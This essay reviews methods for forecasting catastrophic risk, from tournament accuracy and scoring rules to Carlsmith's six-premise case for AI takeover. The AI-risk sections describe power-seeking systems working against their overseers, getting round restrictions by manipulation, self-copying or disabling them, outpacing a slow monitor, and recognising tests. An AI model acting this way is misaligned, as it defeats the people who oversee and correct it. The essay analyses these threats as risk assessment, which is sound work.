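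Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancelled out. The median did not beat the trend rule, though there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

Forecasters shared most of the errors that remained, so taking a median could not correct them. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

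By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In all these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made the experts less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture, which may partly explain why the two groups scored the same. If so, their equal scores are little help in deciding which group to trust on a question that depends mainly on whether change will be fast.

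The four misses on AI are also not independent evidence. Some forecasting researchers regard them as one large correlated error and expect forecasters to do better in future, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Others think the usual technique, starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting slightly for the present case, fails for AI. The second view has gained ground because AI solved one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics in 2026, after leading human and AI forecasters that summer gave it only a 5 per cent chance of doing so that year. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), the forecaster Sempere suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period in which technology changed fairly slowly.

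The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the institute could not use accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. This is not very surprising, because the participants who were most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who make the same predictions for 2025 will be equally accurate whatever happens that year. Their disagreement must be about what happens later, or about how dangerous the same developments would be.

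Someone who quotes good forecasters on extinction can also get quite different answers depending on which ones they choose. Like the superforecasters in the tournament, Sempere's own forecasting group, Samotsvety, has a good short-term record, but it expects more radical change from AI than they did.

### Simple rules against complex methods

The success of the trend line fits a long record in ordinary forecasting. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, cite decades of studies in which experts struggled to beat simple algorithms. Complex statistical methods have often done poorly against simple ones too. In 2015, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods. They counted a method as simple if the people using its forecasts could easily understand it. None of the papers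 showed that complexity improved accuracy on balance, and in the 25 papers with usable figures it raised the average error by 27 per cent. The usual explanation is overfitting, which Ord also gave as a reason to start with a simple model.

Later contests have weakened the case for simplicity. Spyros Makridakis has organised the M-competitions, in which entrants forecast large collections of real data that they have not seen. In the first, published in 1982, complex statistical methods did no better than simple ones. In the fourth, in 2018, the winner combined a standard statistical method with a neural network and was nearly 10 per cent more accurate than a plain average of three simple methods. The entries that used only machine learning all did worse than that average. In the fifth, in 2020, entrants predicted sales of thousands of products at Walmart. Machine learning won, and the top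 entry beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20 per cent, although over 90 per cent of the teams failed to beat that benchmark.

Complex methods seem to predict better than simple ones when they have a lot of relevant data to learn from. The Walmart teams had more than 42,000 related series of sales figures. A researcher who studies the collapse of civilisation has a few dozen ancient cases and no modern ones, so a complex model of collapse is much more likely to overfit. This supports Ord's preference for simplicity and is a reason to be wary of detailed simulations of a global cascade.

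But the simple methods in these contests are quite unlike simple models of extinction. They mostly project the latest value or trend forward. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a no-change rule predicts every year that it won't happen, and is wrong only in the year it does. Halstead's chain from failed harvests to war in South Asia and Fouchier's eight factors are simple in a different sense, and nobody has entered models like those in a forecasting contest.

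### What vague words cost

Futerman's argument that the world is too interconnected for precise forecasts resembles one made in foreign policy. In 2008 James Mattis, later the US defence secretary, drew on complexity theory to argue that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of an action. Many intelligence analysts have avoided numbers for similar reasons. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

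Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers add anything in such a complex field. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a vaguer expression would cover. An analyst who says only "we judge that this will happen" in effect divides all probabilities into two ranges, above and below 50 per cent, so the researchers rounded every forecast above 50 per cent to 75 per cent.

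They measured the loss of accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

| How the forecasts were rounded | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
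|---|---|---|
| Two ranges, as in "we judge" | 31 per cent | 562 per cent |
| Three ranges, as in low, moderate or high confidence | 12 per cent | 236 per cent |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Seven ranges from US intelligence guidelines of 2015 | 0.7 per cent | 6 per cent |

So the forecasts contained information that vague language would have discarded, even in world politics. The superforecasters' losses from rounding look enormous partly because their original errors were so small. If someone gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the error score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25 per cent raises the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high. The superforecasters' median losses were much lower than their average losses, at 142 per cent with two ranges and under 2 per cent with the official seven.

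In the bottom row, seven well-defined phrases preserve nearly all the accuracy of an ordinary forecaster, so most of the harm from using words instead of numbers comes from undefined phrases. A complex-systems analyst who calls a cascade "unlikely" could avoid much of that harm by stating the range of probabilities the word covers.

The comparison is indirect, because Friedman and colleagues did not ask anyone to forecast in words. The forecasts were also short-term, made an average of 76 days ahead. The official scale is useless for the probabilities in most of this dispute, because its lowest category runs from 1 to 5 per cent. On that scale, Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for climate change and Futerman's 2 percentage points would both become 3 per cent.

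### Scenarios can inflate probabilities

Imagining the future in detail can also lead experts to overestimate probabilities. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes experiments in which specialists worked through scenarios for Canada's future, including ways Quebec might secede. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they had imagined in detail. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals were well above that. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most susceptible, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine how each scenario could come true.

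This could happen with a global cascade. Suppose an expert gives a collapse of world trade a 10 per cent chance this century. A workshop then divides the collapse into five routes: war, disease, cyberattack, crop failure and financial crisis. Each route sounds credible, so the expert gives each one 5 per cent. If no two routes can occur together, the total is now 25 per cent, although the expert has learned nothing new about the world. A rise is not always a mistake, because the workshop may have reminded the expert of a route that the first estimate overlooked. Checking that the probabilities of all the outcomes, including "no collapse", add up to 100 per cent would at least force the expert to choose between the two estimates.

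This is a reason to keep scenario exercises separate from estimates of probability, as Futerman does. The exercises can still be useful, because an accurate forecast can miss what matters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power and may well have been right, but they had not thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

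### Scoring forecasts of rare disasters

Tetlock and two co-authors concede in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that nobody knows how much the techniques behind superforecasting improve judgements of rare events with huge consequences. They were replying to Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, and his colleagues, who object that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out the size of the event. Two diseases might each have a 1 per cent chance of killing more than a million people, but one whose death toll has a fat tail is far more likely to kill a billion. That objection seems right, and so does the reply from Tetlock and his co-authors that Taleb's group cannot justify extreme precautions without judging probabilities too, even if only implicitly.

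Ordinary scoring also works poorly for rare events. Sempere imagines a world with a 2 per cent chance of a terrible pandemic each year. One forecaster says 2 per cent every year, which is correct, and another says zero. After 49 quiet years, the correct forecaster's Brier scores total about 0.02 and the other's total zero, so the worse forecaster has the better record. If the pandemic comes in the 50th year, the totals become 0.98 and 1, and the correct forecaster leads by 2 per cent. If it takes more than a century to arrive, which has a 13 per cent chance, the forecaster who said zero is still ahead afterwards.

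The problem grows as the probabilities shrink. When the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected penalty for the error is (*p* − *q*)². A forecaster who says one in a million when the truth is 1 in 1,000 loses about a millionth of a point per question, while the average score in Friedman and colleagues' data was 0.153. Exposing the error would take about 3,000 independent questions of this kind, by the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for laboratories. The penalty for false certainty is much larger under a logarithmic score, but it is infinite for anyone who says zero and is wrong, and 19 per cent of the forecasts in that data were exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

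Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. Suppose someone thinks the experts' 6 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent are equally likely to be right about the risk of extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, their confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50 to 51.3 per cent. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

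There is a little evidence about longer forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The study also found that a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated the specialists' advantage. A 25-year record of success can therefore depend on one disaster not having happened, and the record does not show how close that disaster came to happening.

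People also judge tiny probabilities unreliably. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the tournament's organisers, describes how people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it far too much weight once asked to think about it. The organisers planned to look for better ways of asking. When they published the accuracy results in 2025, they still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

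Forecasters can get some feedback by predicting smaller disasters as well. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause harms of increasing size, from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of that last outcome below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. Researchers can score the forecasts of smaller harms within a few years. Going from a thousand deaths to 800 million still requires the same kind of extrapolation as the curve for terrorist attacks, with the same weaknesses.

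AI forecasters make it easier to ask many more questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its standard test. But that test also consists of questions that resolve soon, and the AI systems have underestimated AI progress just as people have. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute is now trying them on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it as often as they like to count how often a given position ends in disaster. This gives them true frequencies that history cannot provide, but only for a game world whose rules are all known.

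## How the dispute runs in AI risk

The best-known argument that AI could end humanity is the intelligence explosion. As Futerman pointed out, it has a threshold, a feedback loop and no specified mechanism of death, the same features that followers of the simple approach object to in arguments about climate cascades. Yet they rarely dismiss an intelligence explosion as too vague, because they accept that human reasoning cannot fully grasp a system that has improved itself so much.

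If a first round of automated research raises the systems' ability by 10 per cent, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before, the total gain is 10 / (1 − *r*) per cent. This is the formula for climate damage with *r* in place of *f*, and in both cases the alarming conclusion depends on the factor staying high well beyond the range of existing data.

There is still a reason to treat the two cases differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to stop it. The lack of a specified mechanism matters less in that case, because the system could use whichever method worked.

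This defence assumes that such systems would seek power. The usual support is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, including power. But power can be useful for most goals without every capable system pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the idea, which none of the leading defences establishes. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel made the broader complaint that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the amount of effort people were investing because of them.

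### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's own argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power works | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
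| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 per cent | 52 per cent |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their designers' intentions than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 per cent | 14 per cent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
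| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent | 5.1 per cent |

Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe more broadly than extinction or permanent collapse. Following Ord, he counts anything that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, so people could survive the catastrophe in his last premise.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the total would have risen only to about 8 per cent, so he must also have become more worried about a later premise or about routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

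He had warned that the numbers were unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for some routes to the same outcome that the chain leaves out. But he also felt that the whole story was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

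The fifth premise depends on how a complex system would behave. After a trillion dollars of damage, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and countries might agree to ban some systems. But competition might push less cautious developers to carry on. Carlsmith describes these possibilities at length and says they are difficult to analyse in any detail because they involve so many actors and feedback loops. He then puts the chance that humanity fails to contain the problem at 40 per cent. Readers can challenge that figure, which is an advantage of the chain of premises, but multiplying it by the other probabilities does not justify it.

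Carlsmith also worried that the number of premises might affect the answer, since people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. He tried a version with three premises and got 65 per cent × 35 per cent × 20 per cent, or about 4.6 per cent. Its agreement with his six-premise estimate is only weak evidence that the estimate is sound, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

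Some reviewers thought the chain biased the answer downwards by listing what must go wrong. If humanity instead needs six things to go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the risk is 47 per cent. The same choice between "any" and "all" made a large difference to Kemp and colleagues' five layers of climate risk. Carlsmith also wrote a version in which the premises describe things going well, but if its numbers are consistent with the original's, it must give about a 95 per cent chance of survival.

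A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that power-seeking AI will not cause an existential disaster by 2070, which seemed very high to the commenter. For most imagined disasters, 95 per cent confidence that they won't happen would be very low. The objection works only for someone who already expects advanced AI to be dangerous unless people prevent it, so the disagreement is about priors.

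A chain is more useful for finding such disagreements than for settling them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several AI language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI, and found that 82 per cent of the pairs had incompatible conclusions. The differences came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, and seldom from current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Across all subjects on the podcast, speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Podcast guests are not a representative sample,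 but these omissions are a good reason to write the causal steps down.

### Distributions in place of single figures

A model can replace each premise's single probability with a range of possible values. Suppose the right probability for each of six premises is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 90 per cent, independently of the others. The average for each premise is 55 per cent, and multiplying the six averages gives a total risk of 2.8 per cent. Averaging the risk over all 64 combinations of high and low values gives the same result, so these ranges do not change the overall probability.

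The risk is spread unevenly across the 64 combinations. The median result is only 0.6 per cent, and 57 combinations give less than the average. The other seven, in which at least five premises have the high value, contribute 70 per cent of the total risk.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an essay prize, Bates draws a reassuring conclusion from this kind of skew. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent, and Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. The essay's central claim is that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

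The mean misrepresents the typical case, but it is the right number for someone deciding how much to spend on precautions, because they have to allow for the bad combinations without knowing which combination is real. The spread matters more when deciding whether to fund research. If most of the risk lies in a few combinations, finding out whether the world is in one of them could be very valuable.

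Bates also used a geometric mean, which multiplies n estimates together and takes the nth root. For 20 and 90 per cent it gives 42 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 55. Over six premises, using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average lowers the total from 2.8 to 0.6 per cent. Rasmussen's team had combined its two answers for the reactor control rods in the same way, and its reviewers found the choice arbitrary. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI risk*, the forum version of the essay, a reader said that Bates had greatly exaggerated how confident anyone should be in using a geometric mean. Bates defended it as a default but accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for ordinary averages.

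Correlation between the premises can matter even more. If a single unknown fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, makes the probabilities of all six premises high or all six low, the average risk in the example rises from 2.8 to 27 per cent. Carlsmith noticed a related problem in a rough model of his own, where sampling from a range for each premise narrowed his spread of 1 to 40 per cent somewhat but missed some of the correlations. A distribution can therefore look more rigorous than a single figure and still omit the most important correlations.

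### Why a capability trend is not a risk estimate

Some simple trends in AI rest on plenty of data, but as titotal points out, AI has killed far too few people for anyone to fit a reliable curve to the deaths, like the one for terrorist attacks. Such a curve would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe past AI, not the future AI that people are worried about.

Data on what AI can do are much better. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, so researchers can plot how the best score changes over time. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so a trend line like this deserves attention.

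It is most useful for Carlsmith's first premise, about what people can build. It helps little with how hard the systems are to control or what governments do after an accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A risk estimate also needs to cover who would use a capability, against which targets, and what defences they would face.

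Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. The attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. An AI system that makes one step certain raises this to 6 per cent, while one that improves the odds of every step to 80 per cent raises it to 33 per cent. The two systems might score similarly on a general test. To calculate the risk from either system, an analyst would still have to estimate how many people would attempt the attack, how much damage it would do, and how much AI would help the defenders.

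The tests are also imperfect. Experts at the workshop worried that AI systems could recognise when they were being tested, that developers could tailor systems to particular tests, and that the best systems soon reach the maximum score. A good score is fairly strong evidence that a capability exists, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone will use it to cause harm.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

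Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government owes people an explanation before it restricts what they can do, and that nobody can adequately explain an estimate of existential risk from AI. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they think forecasts may help companies.

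In their view, a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these reveals much about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **Theory.** Physics connects the size of an asteroid to the damage it would do. Some researchers have estimated how much computation advanced AI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct answer would leave out the question of control.
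- **Judgement.** In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers for extinction by AI ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation of the kind that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot justify trusting the forecasts based on judgement. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the first would need about 100 million forecasts to score reliably better on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

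That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on averaging the scores for all events, common and rare. Someone could instead look only at the forecasts of 1 per cent. If a forecaster gives that figure for 300 independent events and the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent had been right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. So people can detect a large overestimate if they have a few hundred comparable events. They have none for human extinction, which is the strongest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

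They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a mistaken zero may also push estimates up. They recognise that other biases may lower the estimates but set those aside, arguing that whoever wants to restrict AI must justify the high estimates used to support the restrictions. This reverses Futerman's rule about the burden of proof and has the same weakness. It may be a fair rule for deciding policy, but it gives no reason to believe that the risk is low.

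A commenter on the essay made a similar point. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and the commenter asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor would need a separate argument about the effects of restrictions.

Another reader asked what an estimate of AI risk assumes people will do about the risk. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect it, and a climate scientist can project emissions without new policies. But companies try to make AI do what users want as an ordinary part of building a product, so there is no clear case in which nobody works on safety. Carlsmith's figure already includes the chance that people respond well. A government considering a safety law needs to know how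 much the law would change the risk, which his figure does not show.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they work well alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they favour forecasting AI's performance on tests and its economic effects, but they warn that it matters how a forecasting question defines its terms. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had together given a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams, which they thought revealed little about AI's effects on the world.

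### Gradual collapse

Carlsmith's chain ends with humanity losing power to AI systems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk "decisive" because it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or irreversible decline. The other type is "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

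Researchers usually treat disruptions such as misinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses as social or ethical problems. Society might survive each one alone, but together they could weaken governments, markets and people's trust in one another until even a modest shock could cause a collapse. This scenario is close to the "boring apocalypse" of Liu and colleagues. Testing whether a single AI system can cause a catastrophe would miss this kind of collapse, because it would result from the combined effects of many systems that could not cause one alone.

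Whether disruptions accumulate depends on how fast societies repair the damage. Suppose disruptions reduce a society's ability to cope by 3 per cent a year. If repairs restore 2 per cent a year, that ability halves in about 70 years, but if repairs restore 3 per cent, it does not fall. Kasirzadeh offers no way to measure either rate and leaves locating the critical threshold to other work. The accumulative hypothesis therefore describes a possible route to collapse without showing that the world is on it. Halstead's objection to climate cascades also applies, since almost any social problem could be counted among these disruptions.

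### Systems-safety methods

Engineers have methods for finding dangerous interactions in a particular organisation, which is easier than analysing a whole society. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies three of these methods to a typical AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code. It considers the danger that people can no longer check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

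The paper's team set aside the usual step-by-step probability model for loss of control because there is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophe has yet occurred from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of how inclined AI systems are to misbehave are still immature. The model works better for cyberattacks, because security researchers have a standard list of steps and decades of records. The team also rejected fault trees, because people can lose control even when every part works as intended. For example, an agent can do the damage in five minutes when a monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm.

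The three methods look for different problems:

- **Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis** uses an organisation's published plans to find out who is responsible for each safeguard and what the plans leave unspecified.
- **Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis** maps who controls what, and looks for instructions that would be unsafe if someone gave them too late, or at the wrong time, or not at all.
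- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method** looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can slowly weaken a safeguard without any single failure.

Applying the first method to published safety policies and laws revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict an AI system, and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. They identified someone who could expand the use of a system before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may well have such people without having disclosed them, so the paper treats each gap as a question for the company to answer.

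These results are specific enough for an outsider to check, much like the finding that New Zealand depends on imported fuel. But they come from analyzing a composite company based on public documents, and by the paper's own account, other analysts would probably draw the system differently and find different hazards. Nobody has yet shown that companies that close such gaps have fewer serious incidents. The study also covers only the company itself, so it does not estimate how often a loss of control there would become a disaster for everyone else.

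### Models that may be too complex to solve

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to make up for the lack of data. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, but take no position on whether it is true. They call this hypothesis an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

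An example about a rocket illustrates their method. Alice points her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model can test Bob's argument without being perfectly accurate, but it must include the Moon's motion. A model with a stationary Moon would show the rocket landing safely even if Bob were right.

The argument for extinction is that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to use up its surroundings, that humans need those surroundings to live, and that a powerful enough system would get round any restrictions. A model that tests this argument must therefore meet several conditions:

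- Ideas such as "harm" cannot be built-in labels. If the system merely chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm", the model has assumed away the difficulty of specifying a goal.
- The system can alter or dismantle almost anything around it.
- At least one outcome represents human extinction.
- There is some way round the restrictions, such as manipulating people, making copies, disabling the restrictions, or doing something that the designers did not foresee.

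The modeller must also have made a real attempt to represent the world. A rigorous answer would then require a team of outstanding experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it was nearly optimal. Experts can do this for some versions of poker, but not for anything like the real world. Because each of the other conditions makes the model more complex, Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets them all may be too complex to solve. The risk could then be real but, in the words of their subtitle, "invisible to science".

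Ord advises starting with a simple model and adding complexity only to fix a glaring fault. That advice is hard to apply here because, if Kovarik and colleagues are right, any model simple enough to solve has a glaring fault. A simple model in which humanity survives would then be no more reassuring than a climate damage model that leaves out war, and one in which humanity dies out would not be good evidence of danger either.

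Their argument has limits. They have not proved that a suitable model is impossible, and experts may be able to solve more complex models as mathematical tools improve. They also point out that a model too complex to solve can still be useful for experiments. The hypothesis is about unlimited optimisation, so even a proof would not show how much optimisation is dangerous or whether any real system will reach that level.

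### Stories with numbers attached

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenarios with numerical estimates, as the US government already does for terrorism insurance. Officials write a detailed story, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. For AI, one group would write similar stories, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each event would happen and what it would cost. An agency would publish the combined estimate and keep commissioning stories as long as the benefit of a new one exceeded its cost.

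Their mathematical model divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An imagined disaster that happens λ times a year and costs ξ each time has an expected annual cost of λ × ξ. If an analyst who does not take part in the exercise would think of it with probability π, that analyst's estimate is on average too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

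A disaster that happens once in 200 years and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $500 million a year. If an analyst has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of it, their estimate will be too low by an average of $400 million a year.

The formula shows that stories help only if the underwriters' estimates are about right, because those estimates are its standard of comparison. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated costs, but in their basic model these errors average zero. If vivid stories led underwriters to exaggerate, as happened with the specialists who imagined Canada's future, each new story could make the total worse. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers is a sensible protection, and Carpenter and colleagues expect sceptical underwriters to give the wildest stories very low probabilities. They also show that anxious underwriters could trigger a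 false alarm, especially in the early rounds.

The terrorism exercise supports only half of the proposal, since insurers mainly estimate losses in it, not how likely the attack is. Estimating the cost of a bomb at a known address is much easier than estimating how often AI will cause a disaster that has never happened. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which excludes the kind of fat tail that troubled Weitzman. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the method, and say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

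*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares two other proposals, both designed for more limited disasters than extinction. In one, Malcolm Murray and colleagues break a scenario into steps and use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how far an AI system with a given test score would change each step. A computer repeatedly samples values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage. This method links capability scores to harm, which the trend line alone does not do.

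A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI raised the risk across several types of attack. For some types, it gave attackers new abilities, and for others it let them attack more often or made attacks possible for less skilled people. Researchers could in principle check such models against past losses, but the experts at the workshop said that damage reports vary widely and often do not record whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to tell what would have happened without it.

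The other proposal, by Krystal Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a preset limit. Crossing the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network can include defences as well as attacks and record how one step depends on another, which Carlsmith's single figures do only implicitly. But it needs many numbers. A full table for an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, and experts have little data for filling them in. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, so without extensions it cannot represent AI systems that speed up their own improvement.

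## Acting when the probability is disputed

A preset limit like the one in Jackson and colleagues' network lets people act without agreeing on a probability. An official who will pause a deployment if the risk exceeds the limit needs to know only whether it does. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that different tasks need different amounts of precision. An insurer needs an accurate probability to set a premium. A government choosing which of two equally bad disasters to prepare for may need to know only which is more likely. Groups that want to work together may need only an upper or lower bound they all accept.

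Reducing a vulnerability that several hazards share can require even less agreement about probabilities. Suppose a food reserve costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 from any of five hazards. If everyone agrees that each hazard has at least a 0.3 per cent chance of striking, the total chance is at least about 1.5 per cent, so the expected saving is about 1.5 or more. The reserve is therefore worth its cost even if people disagree about which hazard is most likely.

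Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, finds resilience and risk analysis about equally suitable for unknown threats, because threats are rarely completely unknown and both approaches can use whatever information there is. Some people conclude that resilience suits these threats better, but Baum's view seems right. New Zealand's government can conclude that it should store some fuel without estimating the chance of a nuclear war, but it can't choose between one month's supply and two years' supply without some idea of how likely it is to need the fuel.

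### When the dispute matters

If a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 that has probability *p*, the expected loss is 100 × *p* without the safeguard and 1 with it. Expected value therefore favours the safeguard when *p* is above 1 per cent.

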